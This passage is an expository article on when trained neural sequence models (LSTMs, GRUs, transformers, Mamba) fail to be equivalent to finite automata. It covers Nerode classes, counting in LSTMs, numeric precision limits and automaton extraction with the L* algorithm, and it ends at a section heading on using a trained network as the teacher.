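# When neural sequence models are not finite-state machines

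## Finite automata, their states, and what a neural network has instead

A neural sequence model reads a string of symbols, such as letters, words, or events in a log, one at a time and either classifies the string or predicts the next symbol. A finite automaton is a much simpler device that does the same job with a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. Some trained networks behave exactly like a finite automaton, but others do not, because they count, match nested brackets, or distinguish more input histories than any finite set of states can.

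Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to extract automata from trained networks, mainly because automata can be checked. Algorithms that always terminate can decide whether an automaton ever accepts a forbidden string and whether it agrees with a specification, and a small automaton can be drawn on one page. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying a black box, and found networks that had perfect training and test accuracy but had not learned the intended language. Such extraction assumes that a matching automaton exists. If none does, any extracted automaton disagrees with the network on infinitely many strings, since adding states could fix a finite number of errors, and a proof about the automaton does not establish anything about the network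 on those strings. A procedure that keeps looking for disagreements may then add states for as long as it runs. Weiss and colleagues limit the running time or the automaton's size, because for some networks it would otherwise exceed 30,000 states. The size alone does not show whether a slightly larger automaton would match the network exactly or whether no automaton would.

### Languages and automata

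An *alphabet* is a finite set of symbols, a *string* is a finite, possibly empty sequence of those symbols, and a *language* is any set of strings. A *deterministic finite automaton*, or DFA, consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set Q of states, an initial state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state δ(q, σ) for each state q and symbol σ. The DFA starts in q₀, reads the string one symbol at a time, using δ to update its state, and accepts the string if it ends in a state in F. A language is *regular* if some DFA accepts all of its strings and no others.

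The strings of a's and b's with an odd number of a's form a regular language. A finite automaton can recognize it with two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". Each a switches the state, each b leaves it unchanged, and only the "odd" state accepts.

Every finite language is also regular, since a DFA can have a separate state for each prefix of each string. Regularity is therefore a restriction only when strings can be arbitrarily long. Actual inputs have limited length, but *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), argues that the practical maximum keeps rising and that the limits theory suggests for unbounded length seem to matter for short strings too. It cites experiments from 2020 in which transformers failed to learn the odd-number language, with 1's in place of a's, on strings of 2 to 50 symbols, although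 this language is trivial for an automaton.

### Nerode classes, and why aⁿbⁿ is not regular

While reading a string, an automaton needs to store only what affects how it handles the rest. Two prefixes u and v are distinguishable if, for some continuation w, exactly one of uw and vw is in the language. Prefixes that are indistinguishable from one another form a *Nerode class*. The odd-number language has two classes, the prefixes with an even number of a's and those with an odd number.

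Two prefixes of a language belong to the same class when every continuation has the same outcome after both. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many such classes, and that the smallest DFA for it has one state per class. If two prefixes bring a DFA to the same state, they belong to the same class, so there cannot be more classes than states. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of a DFA that moves from the class of u to the class of uσ on the symbol σ and accepts in the classes whose members belong to the language.

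The language aⁿbⁿ consists of ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. If i and j are different positive integers, the continuation bⁱ turns the prefix aⁱ into aⁱbⁱ, which is in the language, but turns aʲ into aʲbⁱ, which is not. So the prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on all lie in different Nerode classes. Since there are infinitely many classes, no DFA accepts aⁿbⁿ.

If n has an upper limit N, the language is finite and a finite automaton can recognize it. The automaton needs N + 1 states for the number of a's so far, N for the number of b's still needed once the b's have begun, and one for strings that can no longer become valid, which makes 2N + 2. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, give the same count for two cases: 22 states for strings up to n = 10, and 100 for a trained network that had mastered the language up to n = 49. Raising N by one adds two states, even though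 the rule for forming the strings stays the same.

### Three things called "state"

An automaton state is an entry in the finite list Q. A Nerode class is a set of prefixes determined by the language alone. States and classes match one to one in the smallest DFA, but a larger DFA may have several states for one class. A recurrent neural network instead has a *state vector*, a list of real numbers that it carries from one symbol to the next.

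A recurrent network computes hₜ = R(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), where xₜ encodes the current symbol, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state vector and R is a fixed function with trained weights. A classifier f then maps the last vector to accept or reject. R and f correspond to δ and F in a DFA, so Weiss and colleagues describe such a network as a deterministic state machine that may have infinitely many states. The network's language is the set of strings it accepts, which may differ from the language its trainers intended.

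Two prefixes that lead to the same state vector belong to the same Nerode class of the network's language, so infinitely many classes require infinitely many vectors. But a network can have infinitely many vectors and only finitely many classes. For example, suppose a network has a single memory value h, which starts at 0 and becomes h/2 + x after each symbol, where x is 1 for b and 0 for a. The network accepts when h is at least 1. The strings b, bb and bbb give 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and each further b gives a new value. Since h always stays below 2, reading a leaves it below 1, while reading b leaves it at 1 or more. The network therefore accepts exactly the strings that end in b. This language has two Nerode classes, so an automaton with two states recognizes it exactly, even though the network has infinitely many state vectors.

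Extraction methods merge vectors into regions. According to Wiles and colleagues, a region counts as one state when all points in it produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. In some networks, trajectories through arbitrarily close points later diverge to different outputs, so no division of the space into finitely many regions captures the network's behaviour.

How many vectors a network can use depends on its design. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, studied networks in the limit where all weights grow very large, so that every squashing unit settles at one of its extremes. A simple recurrent network with k units then has at most 2ᵏ configurations, however long the input, and accepts only regular languages. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent design whose memory cells can add to their previous contents. With k cells, it reaches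 on the order of nᵏ configurations after n symbols, so it is not limited to regular languages. The limit is an idealisation, and Merrill points out that real networks can learn strategies that it excludes.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, has no state vector of fixed size. It uses attention instead. At each position the network computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every position so far, converts the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to average the positions' value vectors. Because each step uses the whole prefix, implementations keep the keys and values in a cache. In networks of fixed width and depth, each position adds a vector of fixed dimension to the cache (*Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers*, 2026). *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) treats the cache as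 the state of a recurrent network with unlimited memory. It also reports that on four long-range tasks a cache limited to a fixed size performed nearly as well as the full one, in some cases at an eighth of the size, so a network may be able to store far more history than a task uses. Nerode classes still apply to a transformer, since they depend only on which strings it accepts. A growing cache therefore doesn't prove that there are infinitely many classes, just as the infinitely many values of h above didn't.

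### Counters and brackets

Machines with one particular kind of unlimited memory fall between the DFA and the general-purpose computer. A *counter machine* is a finite automaton with k integer counters, all zero at the start. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses a simplified version in which each symbol raises a counter by one, lowers it by one, resets it to zero or leaves it alone. The machine can test whether a counter is zero but has no other access to its value. It runs in *real time*, taking one step per symbol.

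A finite automaton with one counter added can recognize aⁿbⁿ. It has a state for reading a's, a state for reading b's, and a rejecting state that it never leaves. It adds 1 to the counter for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. It moves to the b state at the first b, and to the rejecting state if an a comes after that. It accepts if it ends in the b state with the counter at zero. With a second counter, the same method works for aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

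After n symbols, each counter holds a value between −n and n, so a machine with |Q| states and k counters has at most |Q| · (2n + 1)ᵏ configurations, a number that grows only polynomially with n. This is too few to recognise palindromes with a marked centre, which consist of a string of a's and b's, then the symbol x, then the first string reversed. There are 2ᵐ possible first halves of length m, and each requires a different continuation. For large m, 2ᵐ exceeds the number of configurations, so two first halves must leave the machine in the same configuration. The machine then treats them alike, so it must give the wrong answer on some input. A pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, can recognise these palindromes but not aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which a machine with counters can recognise.

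Brackets show the same division in a form closer to programming languages and syntax. *Dyck-k* is the language of correctly nested brackets of k types. A grammar generates it from the symbol S by repeatedly replacing S with either nothing or (S)S, where the pair of brackets can be of any of the k types. A single counter is enough for Dyck-1, since a string is correct if the number of open brackets never falls below zero and ends at zero. With two types, the order of the open brackets also matters, because the next closing bracket must be "]" after "([" but ")" after "[(". The 2ᵐ strings of m opening brackets all have different correct endings, so the argument about palindromes applies again and no real-time counter machine of this kind accepts Dyck-2. Dyck languages also matter in theory because, as Strobl and colleagues note, intersecting a Dyck language with a regular one and then relabelling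 the symbols can produce any language that a pushdown automaton accepts.

Dyck-k has one Nerode class for each possible sequence of currently open brackets, plus one for strings that already contain an error. It has infinitely many classes because nesting has no limit. Dyck-(k,m), which allows at most m open brackets at once, has finitely many classes and is therefore regular.

### Precision

Whether a network can have infinitely many states at all depends on how finely it represents numbers. Theorists work with three assumptions.

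Under *fixed precision*, every number has the same number of bits, however long the input. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) defines the available numbers, with r integer bits and s fractional bits, as i/2ˢ for whole numbers i from −2ʳ⁺ˢ to 2ʳ⁺ˢ − 1. A recurrent network with finitely many such numbers in its memory has finitely many state vectors, so it is exactly equivalent to a DFA. That DFA may be too large to be useful, since even ten 32-bit numbers have 2³²⁰ possible settings, about 10⁹⁶. Wiles and colleagues compare this to a computer with four gigabytes of memory, which is in principle a finite-state machine, but which people rightly describe as a general-purpose computer that sometimes runs out of space.

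Their second argument, which seems to me the better one, is based on how networks generalise. They report that many networks trained on aⁿbⁿ up to n = 11 also made correct predictions for n = 12 and 13, and one reached n = 18. If these networks had built a separate set of states for each training length, they would have had no states for the longer strings. Both the short and the long strings fit an account in which the memory approaches one fixed point on the a's and moves away from another, at a matched rate, on the b's.

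*Logarithmic precision* lets the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length. This is just enough to store a count; a count of one million, for example, takes 20 bits. A recurrent memory of fixed width then has polynomially many settings, like a counter machine. Weiss and colleagues call their setting "finite precision", even though they credit the LSTM with unbounded counting. A cell that counts to n needs about log₂ n bits, so their result belongs under logarithmic precision as defined here, and Merrill states the condition in that form.

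For transformers, there is a separate reason to let precision grow. A network that spreads its attention evenly over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero at any fixed number of bits once n is large enough. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) concludes that precision must grow with the context length for the network to attend evenly. Actual transformers still run at 16 or 32 bits, as *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) stresses.

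*Unbounded precision* allows arbitrary rational or real numbers. A single rational number can hold any amount of information, and the best-known theorem about recurrent networks depends on this.

### The Turing-machine result

A Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, is a finite automaton that can read and write on an unlimited tape. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) that a recurrent network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. They split the tape at the reading head into two stacks of binary digits and store each stack as one fraction q in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. The network pushes a 0 by computing q/4 + 1/4 and a 1 by computing q/4 + 3/4. It pops a digit by multiplying q by four and subtracting the leading digit. A network of 1,058 units can run any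 program this way, so no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether a given unit ever takes the value 0. If on-off units replace the graded ones, the network becomes a finite automaton and the question becomes decidable.

The theorem has little bearing on trained networks. It allows the network unlimited computing time after the input ends, whereas recurrent networks in practice take one step per symbol. It also requires unlimited precision, and each push uses some up. Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number has room for roughly 15 pushes of a zero in a construction of this type. They add that gradient descent is unlikely to find such a delicate arrangement of weights. Wiles and colleagues cite proofs that a recurrent network subject to noise cannot process non-regular languages robustly, and they expect its errors to become gradually more frequent as strings get longer.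 Counting requires much less. An LSTM can implement a counter with its gates at or near their extreme values, which Weiss and colleagues consider relatively easy to reach and maintain.

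## An LSTM trained to count, and how far its count holds

In 2018 the LSTM was still a standard network for language tasks, and many practitioners treated it as interchangeable with the slightly simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU). In their paper on finite precision, Weiss and colleagues argued that the two differ in kind, because an LSTM can run an unlimited counter and a GRU cannot. They then trained both on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The experiment is small and old, but it shows clearly how an LSTM can learn to count and still count slightly inaccurately.

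### How the memory cell adds and subtracts

An LSTM carries two vectors from symbol to symbol, a memory c and an output h. For each symbol it computes a forget gate f, an input gate i and an output gate o, all between 0 and 1, and a proposal c̃ between −1 and 1. Each of these is a weighted sum of the current symbol's encoding and the previous h, passed through a squashing function: the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) for the gates and tanh for the proposal. Each component of the memory and output then follows

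cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

With the gates and the proposal at their extremes, one component of c is a counter:

| Operation | f | i | c̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| hold | 1 | 0 | any |
| reset to 0 | 0 | 0 | any |

Nothing squashes c itself, so the count can grow as far as the number format allows. The rest of the network receives only tanh(c), which is 0 for a count of 0 and at least 0.76 in absolute value for any other whole number. This is enough to test for zero but not to compare two large counts, since tanh(20) and tanh(30) are both practically 1.

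Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, wrote out the weights of such a network for aⁿbⁿ. Two of its three memory components hold the constant 1, and the third holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. They set the weights that drive the gates to 127 or a small multiple of it. The sigmoid of 127 is less than 10⁻⁵⁵ below 1, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gate to exactly 1. The same happens for any gate input above about 17, so an LSTM that counts exactly needs large weights but not finely tuned ones.

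### Why values between −1 and 1 are not enough

The GRU has no separate memory. Its state follows hₜ = zₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) · h̃ₜ, where the gate z lies between 0 and 1 and the proposal h̃ is the output of a tanh. A single gate sets both shares, so the network can't keep all of the old value and also add all of the new one. Each new state is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. If n + 1 different counts share an interval of length 2, at least two of them lie within 2/n of each other, so the precision needed to tell them apart grows with n. Weiss and colleagues add that, in practice, a GRU that imitates counting has to hold its gates at exact intermediate values, which are much harder to find and maintain than extremes.

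A simple recurrent network, which passes its whole state through tanh at every step, has the same problem. For example, suppose a unit computes tanh(h + 0.1) on each a. Its values begin 0.100, 0.197, 0.289, but the increases shrink and the values approach about 0.61. After about forty a's, the value stops changing in 32-bit arithmetic, so it is the same after a⁵⁰ as after a⁶⁰. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number delays this but doesn't prevent it.

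Weiss and colleagues prove that a single-layer network of tanh units cannot run a binary counter of three or more digits that goes up on one symbol and down on another, if each unit stores one digit as a positive value for 1 and a negative value for 0. At 1, written 001, the "up" symbol must change the middle digit to 1 and the "down" symbol must leave it at 0. At 3, written 011, "up" must change the middle digit to 0 and "down" must leave it at 1. But before the tanh is applied, the two symbols' effects on a unit differ by a constant that does not depend on the current state, and for the middle digit that constant would have to be positive at 1 and negative at 3.

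Replacing tanh with the ReLU function, max(0, x), removes the upper bound on a unit's value. A ReLU network can count by adding up increments in one unit and decrements in another, then comparing the two. However, such networks are notoriously hard to train.

### The experiment of 2018

Weiss and colleagues gave both networks one 10-dimensional layer and trained them to accept or reject whole strings, with n up to 100 for aⁿbⁿ and up to 50 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. For the negative examples, they drew the length of each block separately. Only about one in a hundred negative examples for aⁿbⁿ would have exactly one b too many, so training did little to penalize a network for confusing a⁵⁰b⁵⁰ with a⁵⁰b⁵¹.

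The LSTM handled aⁿbⁿ well up to n = 256, more than twice the training range. Beyond that it rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ instead, and the deviation grew at larger n. The GRU failed inside its training range, accepting aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ for n above 38 and aⁿbⁿ⁺² for n above 97. It stopped accepting aⁿbⁿ for n above 198.

On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the LSTM was correct up to n = 100, again twice the training range. It then began to accept aⁿbⁿ⁺¹cⁿ as well, and above n = 120 it accepted only that incorrect form of the two. The GRU incorrectly accepted a⁹b¹⁰c¹² and stopped accepting aⁿbⁿcⁿ above n = 63.

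Plots of the LSTM's memory show a counter that rises through the a's and falls through the b's. This pattern is still clear on a¹⁰⁰⁰b¹⁰⁰⁰, a string that the network misclassifies. The network for aⁿbⁿcⁿ has two such counters, like the two-counter machine. The GRU's values show no comparable pattern.

Weiss and colleagues also report accuracy on 1,000 random strings per language, in which each block's length differs from a common n by at most 2. The LSTM scored 100% on aⁿbⁿ and 98.6% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, while the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. These figures are less informative than the lengths at which the networks fail, partly because the aⁿbⁿ strings stop at about n = 200, before the LSTM starts to make errors. Also, if the offsets were uniformly distributed, a network that rejected every string would score about 80% on aⁿbⁿ and 96% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, where the GRU scored only 86.9%.

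### Two ways to lose count

According to Weiss and colleagues, the LSTM's gates had not quite reached their extreme values, so the counter might, for example, go up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. After n a's and m b's, its value would be 0.99n − 0.98m. When m = n, this is 0.01n, which reaches 0.5 at n = 50.

Suppose the network accepts a block of a's followed by a block of b's whenever the counter ends less than half a unit from zero. Up to n = 48, it accepts exactly the strings aⁿbⁿ. At n = 49 it accepts both a⁴⁹b⁴⁹ and a⁴⁹b⁵⁰, and from n = 50 on it never accepts aⁿbⁿ. At n = 98 the counter returns to exactly zero after 99 b's, and around n = 150 the network starts accepting strings with two extra b's. The trained LSTM showed the same pattern with a smaller error. If its classifier also accepted counters within half a unit of zero, a failure just above n = 256 means that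 the amount added for each a and the amount subtracted for each b differed by about 0.002.

In exact arithmetic, the drifting network's language is still not regular. For every n there is some m for which the network accepts aⁿbᵐ. If a prefix has at least two more or two fewer a's, the same m b's leave the counter at least 1.98 − 0.5 = 1.48 from zero, and the network rejects. The prefixes a², a⁴, a⁶ and so on therefore all lie in different Nerode classes, so no DFA accepts this language. But the language also differs from the intended one. The two agree on strings up to n = 48, so an extraction procedure that compared its automaton with the network only on those strings would accept an automaton with 98 states.

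A forget gate slightly below 1 has a different effect. Let f = 0.999 and let the steps be exactly +1 and −1. The counter loses a thousandth of its value at every symbol, so it can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000, however many a's arrive. It takes 693 b's to bring the counter from 1,000 to within half a unit of zero. For every n above about 7,500, this network therefore accepts aⁿbᵐ only when m = 693. Because all those prefixes lead to the same outcomes, a finite automaton is enough for the blocks of a's and b's considered here. Whether the extraction target of a nearly correct counter is a DFA can depend on which of two small errors the counter makes.

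### What "finite precision" allows

Weiss and colleagues say that a finite-precision LSTM counts without limit. This seems to contradict the earlier point that a recurrent network with a fixed number of bits is equivalent to a DFA. A network whose state consists of d numbers of p bits each has at most 2^(pd) state vectors, so it can't recognise aⁿbⁿ.

The two claims use "finite precision" differently. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, spell out the definition that Weiss and colleagues rely on, which fixes the number of bits after the binary point but sets no limit on the number before it. An LSTM's memory cell can then hold any whole number, while a GRU's state, which stays between −1 and 1, has only finitely many values. This difference depends on the unlimited integer bits, so both networks are finite-state once the total number of bits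 is fixed.

For the LSTM in the experiment, the bound of 2^(pd) is far too large to matter. A counter reaches its limit much sooner because of rounding. The 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 but not the next one. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ rounds back to 2²⁴, and the counter stops increasing. In the 16-bit format float16, which keeps 11 significant digits, it stops at 2¹¹ = 2,048.

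A counter whose gates are exactly 1 therefore recognises a regular language in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. It accepts aⁿbⁿ for every n up to 2²⁴, and after any larger number of a's it accepts exactly 2²⁴ b's. By the count given earlier for bounded aⁿbⁿ, the smallest DFA for this language has 2 · 2²⁴ + 2 = 33,554,434 states. In float16, the smallest DFA has 4,098. Lan and colleagues describe their hand-built network as correct for any n, but this holds only with unlimited integers, and any program that runs the network in a fixed number format fails once n is large enough.

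### Whether training finds an exact counter

None of these limits explains why the LSTM failed just above n = 256. Later work examined whether that failure was specific to one training run.

Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, varied the training data for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, and tested the network after every pass through the data. Networks often generalised to the longest strings when all training lengths were equally common or when very short and very long strings were the most common. A wider range of training lengths also helped. More hidden units made the results more stable from one pass to the next, but did not necessarily let the networks count further.

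Recognizing aⁿbⁿ requires a counter to switch from counting up to counting down only once, while Dyck-1, the language of balanced brackets of one type, can require any number of switches. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained networks with three hidden units on bracket strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. Nine of ten LSTMs made no errors on 5,000 of these longer strings, and the tenth made one. The median GRU classified 84% of the strings correctly, and the median tanh network 7%. An LSTM could learn the task with a single hidden unit. When six types of bracket were interleaved freely, each needing its own count, six of the eight units in one LSTM each tracked the depth of one type. Every network failed when two types of bracket had to nest properly inside each other, which requires a stack.

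Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can perform unbounded counting, but tests on strings of 100 symbols can't establish that. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) repeated the training with single-cell networks and tested them on 100 bracket strings of 1,000 symbols. No LSTM classified any of the strings correctly. On average, the LSTMs made their first error at about symbol 917, compared with 472 for the GRUs. One ReLU network classified 4% of the strings correctly, and no other network got any right, although ReLU networks did worse than LSTMs on average. A ReLU counter doesn't need saturated gates, so training occasionally gets close enough to the right weights.

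They also built test strings that rise to a fixed depth and come back down, such as 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. Most LSTMs failed shortly before symbol 1,000, so the count had returned to zero too early. The networks did better on strings that turned back at smaller depths. Steps of unequal size would accumulate the same error at any depth, whereas a forget gate below 1 loses more when the count is higher. The leak therefore seems to me a likelier cause than the mismatch between 0.99 and 0.98, though both may be present. El-Naggar and colleagues found saturated activations in only a few networks.

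A network with one linear cell, hₜ = U · hₜ₋₁ + s, shows most clearly how exact the weights must be. The step s is a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, asked when such a cell ends at zero for strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and for no others. The string "()" must give zero, so b = −Ua. The strings "(())" and "()()" must also give zero, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves b − a = U(b − a). So either U = 1, which makes b = −a, or a = b. But a = b would force U to be −1, and then "((" would also end at zero. The cell therefore counts correctly only if U is exactly 1 and the two steps are exactly opposite. Cells trained on strings of 2, 4 and 8 brackets came closer to these values as the strings got longer, but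 generally did not reach them.

An LSTM's gates can reach exactly 1 because rounding turns a range of large gate inputs into that value. Lan and colleagues tested whether training reaches this range. They trained LSTMs of the same size as their hand-built one in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the common safeguards against overfitting. The best network accepted aⁿbⁿ up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. The largest n in its training set was 21. However, the researchers had picked this network by its loss on strings up to n = 71, so it counted correctly for only one value of n beyond those used to select it.

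They attribute this failure to the training objective rather than bad luck. Their random source adds another pair of letters with probability 0.7, so strings with n of 73 or more have a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹², and getting them wrong adds almost nothing to the loss. On the training data, the hand-built and trained networks had practically the same loss, 0.358. The usual penalties on large weights, L1 on their absolute values and L2 on their squares, then favor the trained network over the exact, hand-built counter, because saturating the gates takes large weights. With a light L2 penalty, the lowest loss near the hand-built network was about 37,000, compared with 42 near the trained one.

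The ranking reverses under a *minimum description length* objective, which penalises the number of bits needed to write the weights as fractions. A weight of 127 therefore gets a smaller penalty than a small number with many digits. The measure changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot optimise it directly. Lan and colleagues also examined only the neighbourhood of each network, and they allow that better solutions may exist elsewhere.

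In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with networks that were already exact and continued searching from there, mostly with an evolutionary algorithm. The networks were small, free-form recurrent networks, not LSTMs. Under L1, L2 or no penalty, the search replaced the exact aⁿbⁿ counter with networks that fitted the training sample better. When the search could also change the architecture, test loss ended 11.4% above the optimum with L2 and 13.0% above it with no penalty, compared with 0.1% for description length. When it could change only the weights, all four objectives stayed within 0.2% of the optimum. This second result is much weaker evidence against ordinary training, but the test loss weights strings by their probability, so it would barely change if a counter failed only at large n. Gradient descent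 with the standard penalties also moved away from the exact solutions and made test performance worse.

### The same counter in state-space models

State-space models, such as Mamba, are recurrent networks that can be trained in parallel over all positions of a string. Sarrof and colleagues write one layer as hₜ = A(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ), computed component by component. This resembles the LSTM's memory update, except that A and B depend only on the layer's current input, not on its previous state. If A is always 1 and B is +1 or −1 depending on the symbol, the layer counts. Sarrof and colleagues prove that such models can predict which symbols may come next in aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1, provided that the number of integer bits is unlimited.

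The same models go beyond finite automata in one respect, but fail on a language that a two-state automaton recognises. In Mamba and similar designs A is never negative, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that no such model can tell whether strings of every length contain an even number of 1's. On a long run of 1's, the layer's outputs settle towards a limit and can no longer alternate between "even" and "odd". The state may still hold the exact count, but the layers that read it normalise it first and cannot recover whether the count is odd.

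Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on strings of up to 50 symbols, and it was right on all aⁿbⁿ test strings in that range. On strings of 51 to 100 symbols (n from 26 to 50), models with one to three layers scored between 4.1% and 21.3%, and on longer strings they scored 0%. On Dyck-1, the scores over the same ranges fell from 100% to between 49% and 63%, and then to 14% or less. Transformers, which count by averaging over positions, scored 100% on both languages up to 150 symbols in an earlier study that Sarrof and colleagues cite. Mamba kept perfect accuracy on longer strings for the regular languages that its design can express, so it did not have a general problem with length. Sarrof and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the size of the state values. In their constructions, these values stay bounded for those regular languages but grow with the count for aⁿbⁿ and Dyck-1.

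## Automaton learning on networks trained on balanced brackets

The LSTMs described above counted brackets only approximately. In their 2018 extraction paper, Weiss and colleagues ran the automaton-learning algorithm L* on two other networks trained on balanced brackets. L* always finds the exact automaton for a regular language if its queries are answered correctly. On the bracket networks, it produced a series of ever larger automata until time ran out. Such a series can have several causes, which look alike because of what L* does in each round.

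### How L* works

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an unknown language by sending two kinds of query to a *teacher*, which can be any program that can answer them. A *membership query* contains a string, and the teacher reports whether the string is in the language. An *equivalence query* contains a hypothesis automaton. The teacher either accepts it or returns a *counterexample*, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

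L* stores the replies in an *observation table*. Each row belongs to a prefix s and each column to a continuation e, and the entry is 1 if the string se is in the language and 0 if it is not. Some of the prefixes are *access strings*, each of which stands for one state of the hypothesis. The other rows extend an access string by one symbol and show where the transitions lead. At the start, the only access string and the only column are the empty string ε. A round then goes as follows:

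1. Fill the empty entries with membership queries.
2. Check whether the table is *closed*, which means that every extension has the same entries as some access string. If an extension has entries that no access string has, make it an access string, add its own one-symbol extensions and go back to step 1.
3. Build the hypothesis. It has one state for each access string, and the state accepts if the entry under ε is 1. From the state of s, the symbol σ leads to the access string whose entries match those of sσ.
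4. Send the hypothesis as an equivalence query, and stop if the teacher accepts it.
5. Otherwise, find a suffix of the counterexample that exposes the error, add it as a column and go back to step 1.

To find the suffix in step 5, the learner cuts the counterexample w into a first part u and a rest v, replaces u with the access string of the state that the hypothesis reaches after u, and sends the result as a membership query. If the cut is at the start of w, the string is unchanged, and the reply is the correct classification of w. If the cut is at the end, only an access string is left, and the reply is the hypothesis's classification of w. These two replies differ, so the reply changes between some pair of neighbouring cuts. The v of the later cut becomes the new column. In this column, one extension differs from the only access string it matched before, so the table is no longer closed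 and the next hypothesis has at least one more state.

### A trace on one type of bracket

In this example, the target language is Dyck-1 with the symbols "(" and ")", and the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample. The table starts with one column, ε. The empty string is balanced, so its entry is 1. The string "(" has a different entry, 0, so it becomes the second access string. Its extensions "((" and "()" have the entries 0 and 1, which both already occur, and the table is closed.

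The first hypothesis has an accepting state for ε and a rejecting state for "(". Since ")" also has the entry 0, either bracket leads from the accepting state to the rejecting one. In the rejecting state, "(" keeps the automaton there and ")" returns it to the accepting state. The hypothesis therefore accepts "))", and the teacher returns this string as a counterexample.

After the first ")", the hypothesis is in the same state as after "(". Replacing that first symbol with "(" gives "()", which is balanced, whereas "))" is not, so ")" becomes a new column. The prefix "(" now has the entries 0 1 and the prefix ")" has 0 0, so ")" becomes an access string. It represents a failed state, because no string that begins with a closing bracket is balanced. The prefix "((" also has the entries 0 0, so it leads to the failed state too. The hypothesis now has three states, for no open bracket, one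 open bracket and failure, and accepts exactly the balanced strings of depth 1 or less.

The shortest counterexample is now "(())". The hypothesis confuses "((" with ")", but the continuation "))" completes only the first of them. With "))" as a column, "((" has entries of its own and becomes the fourth access string. The closed table is:

| Prefix | ε | ) | )) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (access string) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
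| ( (access string) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ) (access string) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (( (access string) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| )( | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| )) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ((( | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (() | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four-state hypothesis handles depth 2 and sends "(((" to the failure state. The same pattern repeats in every later round. The hypothesis for depth d has d + 2 states, one for each number of open brackets from 0 to d and one for failure. The shortest counterexample is d + 1 opening brackets followed by d + 1 closing ones, and it adds one column and one state. The table for depth d has 2d + 5 rows and d + 1 columns, so the number of membership queries grows with the square of the depth.

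### Why L* terminates, and when it doesn't

If the language has N Nerode classes and the teacher makes no mistakes, L* stops after at most N equivalence queries and returns the smallest DFA for the language. Any two access strings differ in some column, which is a continuation that tells them apart, so they belong to different Nerode classes. There are therefore at most N access strings. The first hypothesis already has one, and each counterexample adds at least one more, so the teacher can return at most N − 1 counterexamples. For a regular target, the running time is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample, as Weiss and colleagues note in the extended version of their paper.

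If there are infinitely many Nerode classes, N is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. Each round still ends, because a table with k columns has at most 2ᵏ different rows and so can be closed in finitely many steps. But every hypothesis is a DFA, and no DFA accepts the language, so a correct teacher can always find another counterexample. L* therefore keeps generating larger hypotheses and never stops. The table never reveals that the target is not regular, because every hypothesis agrees with all the replies collected so far.

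### A trained network as the teacher

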